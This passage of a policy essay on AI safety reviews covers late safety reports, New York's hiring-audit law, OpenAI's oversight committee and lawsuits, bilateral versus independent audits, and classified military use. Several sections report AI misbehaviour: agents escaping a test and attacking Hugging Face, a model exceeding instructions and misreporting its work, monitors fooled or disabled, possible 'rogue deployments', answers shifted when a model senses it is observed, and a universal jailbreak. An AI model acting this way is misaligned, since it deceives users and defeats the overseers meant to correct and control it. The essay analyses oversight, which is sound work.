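The parents of Adam Raine have since cited the compressed testing in their lawsuit over his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. The protocol that employees complained about was for catastrophic risks, so even if the testing was too short, another month of tests about biological weapons might not have shown how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager.

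### Late safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google and xAI each released a leading model in 2025 without the safety report that outsiders expected. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, both companies signed voluntary commitments to be open about how they assess severe risks.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. It published a short model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later and a fuller version at the end of April. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment, and Google said it was keeping its promises.

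Calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk to its users. The delay did not mean that Google had skipped the tests, but anyone who relied on Gemini during those three weeks had only Google's word that the tests had gone well.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report at all, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. As with Gemini, nobody has publicly traced an injury to the missing report.

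Google and xAI later published model documentation more promptly. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework that same month. xAI also released Grok 4.1 that month and published its model card at the same time.

California's SB 53 now requires both companies to issue a report at release. The law does not count access as deployment if it is given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to use that exception for an "experimental" release, but the argument would be weak if the public could use the model for ordinary work.

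### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's compulsory audit of automated hiring tools has become so narrow that it hardly applies. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an annual independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The city narrowed the law's reach through its definition of a covered tool. Under its rules, an employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that scores applicants with software but gives an interview equal weight may not need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions.

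The audit of the tools the law does cover is also narrow. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor does not have to check for discrimination by age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a very low one still complies.

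In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they could not tell whether an employer with no posted audit had broken the law or had not used a covered tool.

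A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mostly on complaints for enforcement and had received only two in about two years. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants often can't know that software rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right department.

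The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Nobody has proved that all 17 broke the law, but the gap suggests that the department's check was too shallow to show whether employers were complying.

### When a developer narrows its own standard

A developer that writes its own standard can narrow it without anyone's permission. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it would test for before release. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Another researcher, not affiliated with OpenAI, thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through the terms of service, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

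The second researcher has a point about the difficulty, but terms of service only prohibit certain uses. They don't measure how persuasive a model has become. OpenAI did at least announce the change, so people could object to it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework, which remains in effect, provides for third parties to run evaluations and test safeguards. The new framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", according to the campaign Not For Private Gain. It also applies mostly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally.

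The difference matters legally because OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new framework. It could apparently stop using outside testers without breaking the promise the state can most easily enforce. There is no sign that it plans to, and it has since signed its agreements with the four embedded evaluators.

A watchdog claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*), and no public ruling has settled it.

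### The record of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that is supposed to prevent skipped reviews. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in November 2025 that the committee could request delays but declined to say whether it ever had, citing confidentiality (Fortune, 2025).

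He said more as a witness in Musk v. Altman. He testified that, besides its two formal requests for delay, the committee had "many other times" held up a model by asking for information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. His testimony is evidence that the committee has done more than approve whatever it receives. OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot judge whether the committee caught the most important problems.

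OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors meant to read its models' reasoning "did not run" during the July 2026 evaluation in which its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation in late June but advised that they did not need to stop it.

The campaign asks whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures and, if so, what the committee did. The public record contains no answer. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is useful but comes after the event.

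The committee's known interventions all concerned model releases, whereas the attack came from a test of models that customers didn't yet have. On paper, the committee has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained whether those actions include starting a risky test. The committee's members are also part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. They could review a few releases a year but could hardly follow every evaluation.

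In September 2026, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can affect a commercial decision, though it is unclear from reports whether the committee was involved.

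### The three dismissed researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

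Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express reports in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* that the company also claimed "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three fired researchers had published. OpenAI said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations.

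Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details of a personnel case private, but it can't expect outsiders to accept a finding they can't examine. The researchers obviously have an interest in being believed, but Korbak's complaint that he got no details is specific enough for OpenAI to answer.

The dismissals could weaken reviews whichever side is right. Evaluators depend on employees to point them to the right documents, and the three dismissed employees warned that their former colleagues were becoming afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the next month. It is much harder to find out whether OpenAI's engineers now speak less freely to METR's staff.

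### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

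The complaint adds that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security measures could not reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The state also says OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict controls and constant oversight. If so, people relied on the company's own assurance, which it had no independent reviewer to confirm.

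California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. That count doesn't measure how serious the incidents were, and the office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about them. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

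OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It points out that it published a technical report and an independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI is right that it isn't the only company with the problem, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, but that doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI ignored warnings.

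No court has ruled on these allegations. *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (Hindustan Times) reports that the state is suing under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and that it wants penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. As reported, the state does not claim that OpenAI had a legal duty to get an outside review before the test. The case could produce the best public record so far of how a frontier developer decides that a test is safe to run, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that no evaluator could demand.

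### Sorting the cases

An organization skips a review if it deploys a system before the review happens. The Royal Free did this when it sent patients' records to DeepMind and assessed the effect on their privacy only afterwards. A shortened review has too little time, and a narrowed one leaves out questions, systems or people it should cover. An unpublished review may have been thorough, but the public can't see the results when it needs them. Some cases belong in more than one group.

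| Case | Review that was due | What is established | What is disputed or unknown | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Approval by the joint Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft tested an early version before the board's review | How firmly OpenAI objected | Skipped |
| Other GPT-4 features, 2022 | The same board's approval | No public finding | Whether Altman overstated the approvals, and whether OpenAI released anything unapproved | Possibly skipped |
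| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | The same board's approval | No public finding | Whether OpenAI released it without review, as Musk's lawyer claimed | Allegedly skipped |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risk | OpenAI ran tests and published its system card almost three months after launch | Whether the deadline left important work undone | Allegedly shortened; unpublished at launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | A safety report at release | Google published a short one three weeks late | Whether an "experimental" release needed one | Unpublished at release |
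| Grok 4, 2025 | A safety report at release | xAI published one six weeks late | How thorough the tests were before release | Unpublished at release |
| New York City hiring tools | A yearly bias audit | Researchers found audits from 18 of 391 employers | How many of the others needed one | Narrowed; often unpublished |
| OpenAI's persuasion tests, 2025 | Tests before release, under its earlier framework | OpenAI dropped the category | Whether other safeguards are enough | Narrowed |
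| OpenAI's cyber tests, 2026 | Monitoring, and perhaps approval by the Safety and Security Committee | The monitors did not run | What the committee knew, and whether OpenAI ignored warnings | Monitoring skipped; committee's role unknown |

The dismissals don't belong in the table, because nobody has shown that they stopped or limited a particular review. The committee's two formal delays don't belong there either, because in both cases the review held a model back.

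Microsoft's admission about India took about two years to emerge, and the directors' complaints about GPT-4 took longer to reach a courtroom. Other reviews from 2025 and 2026 may therefore have failed in ways that nobody outside the companies knows about yet. It is also possible that most were sound and the public hears mainly about the failures.

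## When are bilateral terms enough for a certificate?

Bilateral terms may be enough in some cases, even though the safety board that Microsoft bypassed in India was bilateral. The two parties can often check a product sooner and more cheaply than an outside body could, and for many uses of AI nobody else has much at stake.

Few people defend private terms as a permanent arrangement for frontier models. The Trump administration comes closest to doing so. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let them continue policing themselves, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic work under private terms while asking for legal requirements. There are still serious arguments for private terms.

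### Speed and flexible methods

A review can start much sooner under a contract than under a law. Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days later. The Illinois legislature passed its audit requirement in May, but the first audits are due in 2028. If models become dangerous before then, an imperfect agreement already in place may be more useful than a better law that takes effect later.

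Bilateral agreements let reviews start quickly, which is a good reason to sign them while legislators work. But the developer sets the release date, which can leave too little time for the review. NPR found that SecureBio agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, reduced the scope of its assessment, and then got only four. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single access point with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests even in the time they have.

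OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in 2026 shows how bilateral terms can leave a certificate incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed this with its own tests, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The safeguards may have been fine, but OpenAI was in effect certifying its own model because no one else could vouch for the released version.

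Private terms also let evaluators change their methods quickly. Ziosi and colleagues warn that legislating too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed. In August, Transluce reported that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be. They answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). If a law had prescribed a particular test in July, updating it to account for this finding might have taken years.

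A law can require a review and specify who may do it without prescribing the tests. Illinois does roughly this, since its auditors must follow professional standards but can choose their methods. The need for flexibility is a reason to keep test questions out of legislation, but it doesn't justify letting the developer decide whether the review happens.

### Expertise inside the developer

A developer's staff usually understand its models best. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Engineers may well talk more openly to a reviewer their company has invited than to one a court has sent.

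This is a good reason to involve the developer in gathering and explaining the evidence, but not to let the developer make the decision. Boeing's engineers knew more about MCAS than anyone at the FAA, and the certification failed partly because they didn't have to share what they knew.

Close contact also has a drawback. Chiodo worries that auditors who get a desk at the company and join the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the embedded arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Her description seems too strong, because METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedding, though three weeks is little time for friendships to form.

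### What secrecy can justify

Developers fear that a detailed report could help competitors, and that evaluators could leak secrets or lose them to hackers. These fears are reasonable, as the theft of METR's key showed.

Secrecy rarely justifies going without an independent reviewer, even when it justifies not publishing a report. Anthropic let six embedded METR employees see most of what its own risk teams see, while withholding its most sensitive material. If 600 employees can already see the same material, adding six reviewers increases the number of people with access by 1%. A reviewer who also works for a rival is riskier than an ordinary employee, but a contract can forbid reviewers from working for rivals. In Europe, a notified body reads a confidential technical file, and the public sees little more than the certificate.

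The harder problem is who decides what is secret. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". He goes too far, because a report on biological risks might contain instructions that nobody should publish. Edwards makes the better point that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An outside arbiter could read each disputed passage in confidence and rule on it. The public would then have a reason to trust the published text, even if it saw only one page.

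### Too few auditors

The evaluation field is growing quickly from a small base. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR says a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

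METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent even though it had advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Money is not its main obstacle, since $71 million would pay 50 people that salary for nearly three years. Hashim (2026) complains in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that AI companies are hiring many of the outside experts who could scrutinise them.

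Some tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require his team to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

The sceptics are right that small teams will miss things. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. But private terms don't add auditors, and they let developers decide what the few existing ones will look at.

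METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. By a rough calculation, twenty reviewers working 46 weeks a year could do about 33 assessments of that size. That would cover six questions at each of five frontier developers, but not thousands of ordinary products. The shortage of reviewers is therefore a reason to reserve deep audits for the riskiest deployments and let buyers check their own office software.

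### The rival positions

*Compulsory independent audit* has the broadest support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, also wants the government to oversee the evaluators. He told CNBC that evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". Representatives Trahan and Obernolte included independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July with Fathom's help. Google has also called for audits under government oversight.

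A legal duty would fix the bargaining problem, but legislators can't create competent auditors by passing a law. If they required deep audits of every AI product next year, most companies would probably get shallow ones.

Review graded by risk would avoid this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want new rules to target only development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. The rules should impose little burden if the danger never appears, and should not create a regulator that someone could misuse. They are writing about AI that automates AI research, but these criteria are sensible for certification too. The weak point is how systems are classified, because a developer that can declare its own system low-risk can avoid the audit that would have shown otherwise.

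*Direct government approval* has already happened, in improvised form. In June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and said he didn't want this to be the long-term arrangement. Hashim considers the arrangement a licensing regime in practice. He is glad the government acted but acknowledges that it had no defined standard for a safe release. Without one, approval is a negotiation between a developer and one very powerful counterpart, so it has some of the faults of other bilateral terms.

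*Scepticism about AI audits* applies to every arrangement. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research agrees that results often reveal little about behaviour outside the test setting, but he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. The sceptics have a strong case against certifying that a frontier model is "safe", but a much weaker one against certifying that a triage assistant missed fewer than one emergency in 1,000 last year. Their doubts also don't favour private terms, because a business partner can't learn any more from an uninformative test than an independent auditor can.

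### When two parties may settle a risk

The earlier discussion of consent suggests that two parties may settle a risk between themselves only if they bear it and understand it. This principle divides the cases better than any of the arguments above.

For bilateral terms to be enough, the parties must bear the harm themselves, because people bargain mainly over their own losses. Suppose a safeguard for the triage assistant costs $500,000 a year and prevents one missed heart attack a year, which would do $2 million of harm to a patient. If few patients ever discover the mistake and sue, the vendor and hospital might expect to pay only 10% of that harm, or $200,000. The safeguard would then cost them $300,000 a year more than it saves them, even though the harm it prevents is four times its cost. Both could be honest and well informed and still leave it out.

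Bilateral terms are enough only if both parties understand the risk, because a party can't meaningfully agree to a danger it doesn't know about. A buyer that can't test a system may accept it only because the seller sounds confident. An independent tester can sometimes supply the missing knowledge, and the two parties can then decide for themselves.

Read strictly, the principle would forbid almost every contract, since most deals affect someone else a little. A more reasonable reading ignores small effects on outsiders that ordinary law already handles. The principle also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because two parties who meet both conditions are still free to choose badly.

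Suppose an architecture firm buys an assistant that summarises its internal meetings. The firm and the vendor agree that it may miss at most 2% of the decisions made in them, and the firm checks this against recordings of old meetings. If the assistant does worse, the firm loses some time and the vendor loses a customer. Bilateral terms are enough for a certificate here, and independent auditors are too scarce to use on such a case. Bilateral terms would not be enough if the firm used the summaries to decide whom to dismiss, because its employees would then bear a serious risk.

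The hospital group can understand part of the risk by testing the assistant on past cases, but it can't see how the underlying model will change. It bears some of the financial risk, while patients bear the physical risk. So the certificate needs an independent reviewer, and patients' representatives should have a say in the limit on missed emergencies. The contract should still require the vendor to report updates and keep records.

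**A public frontier model.** A developer and an evaluator fall far short of both conditions. A cyberattack made possible by the model could harm people who never use it, and the GPT-5.5 case shows that even a skilled government tester may not know how good the final safeguards are. A bilateral evaluation can be excellent evidence, but the two parties have no standing to accept the risk for everyone else.

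**A model used only inside its developer** can harm outsiders, even though the developer has no customer to protect. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

Developers may not fully understand this risk either. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and planning. METR also studied four developers and concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents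 run without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not yet hide a large one from an active investigation.

An internal model therefore needs independent review at least as much as a public one. It has no release date to trigger a review, so METR's preference for periodic assessments of the whole company makes sense. These assessments would also weaken the argument from speed, because no release would have to wait for one.

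### Classified government use

Classified work is the hardest case for independent review, because the customer needs secrecy and has a public mandate. In early 2026 Anthropic asked the US defence department to agree by contract not to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for anything it considered lawful.

When Anthropic refused, President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for these actions "slim".

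On 1 May the department announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). Oracle also signed, bringing the total to eight, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

At least one Pentagon agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to a person familiar with it cited in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). OpenAI says it has ruled out domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions. The Decoder reports that legal experts doubt this means much unless the contract explicitly excludes those uses.

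Outsiders can check very little of this. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the same lawsuit revealed that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate measures only one kind of error, so a system that never refused anything would score perfectly even though it would carry out every forbidden request.

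The courts have considered a different question, whether the government may exclude a supplier that insists on limits. The California court ruled against the government in August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two courts applied different laws. The California case depended on whether an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covered manipulation by "any person".

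The appeals court majority in Washington accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon thought it had paid for, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

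Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Whatever the court decides, its ruling won't certify that Claude or any replacement is safe for a particular mission.

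The government has a better claim to settle these terms than a hospital does, because voters can remove its leaders and a private company has no mandate to run the armed forces. But most of the risk falls on people under surveillance and civilians near a target, rather than on the department and its supplier, and the foreigners among those people can't vote. A rule that permits every lawful use protects people only as well as the law does, and Amodei argues that current law would allow mass surveillance through commercially available data.

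A classified mission can't be audited publicly, but a reviewer with a security clearance could still audit it. The reviewer should come from outside both the company and the military chain of command. GAO, which works for Congress, could supervise the work and bring in cleared specialists. They could test whether the system refuses forbidden requests and obeys permitted ones, and check the logs for whether a person approved each action that needed approval. The full findings could go to the congressional committees that oversee the military, and the public could get a short statement of who did the review, when, and whether the system met its conditions.

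Such a review could replace the public audit report, and people would no longer have to rely on the word of the two parties to the contract. The decision about which uses to allow would still have to be made publicly. The government could usually publish the limits on use without revealing any mission, and Congress could write them into law. The reviewers would also need a security clearance and deep knowledge of frontier models, and very few people have both.
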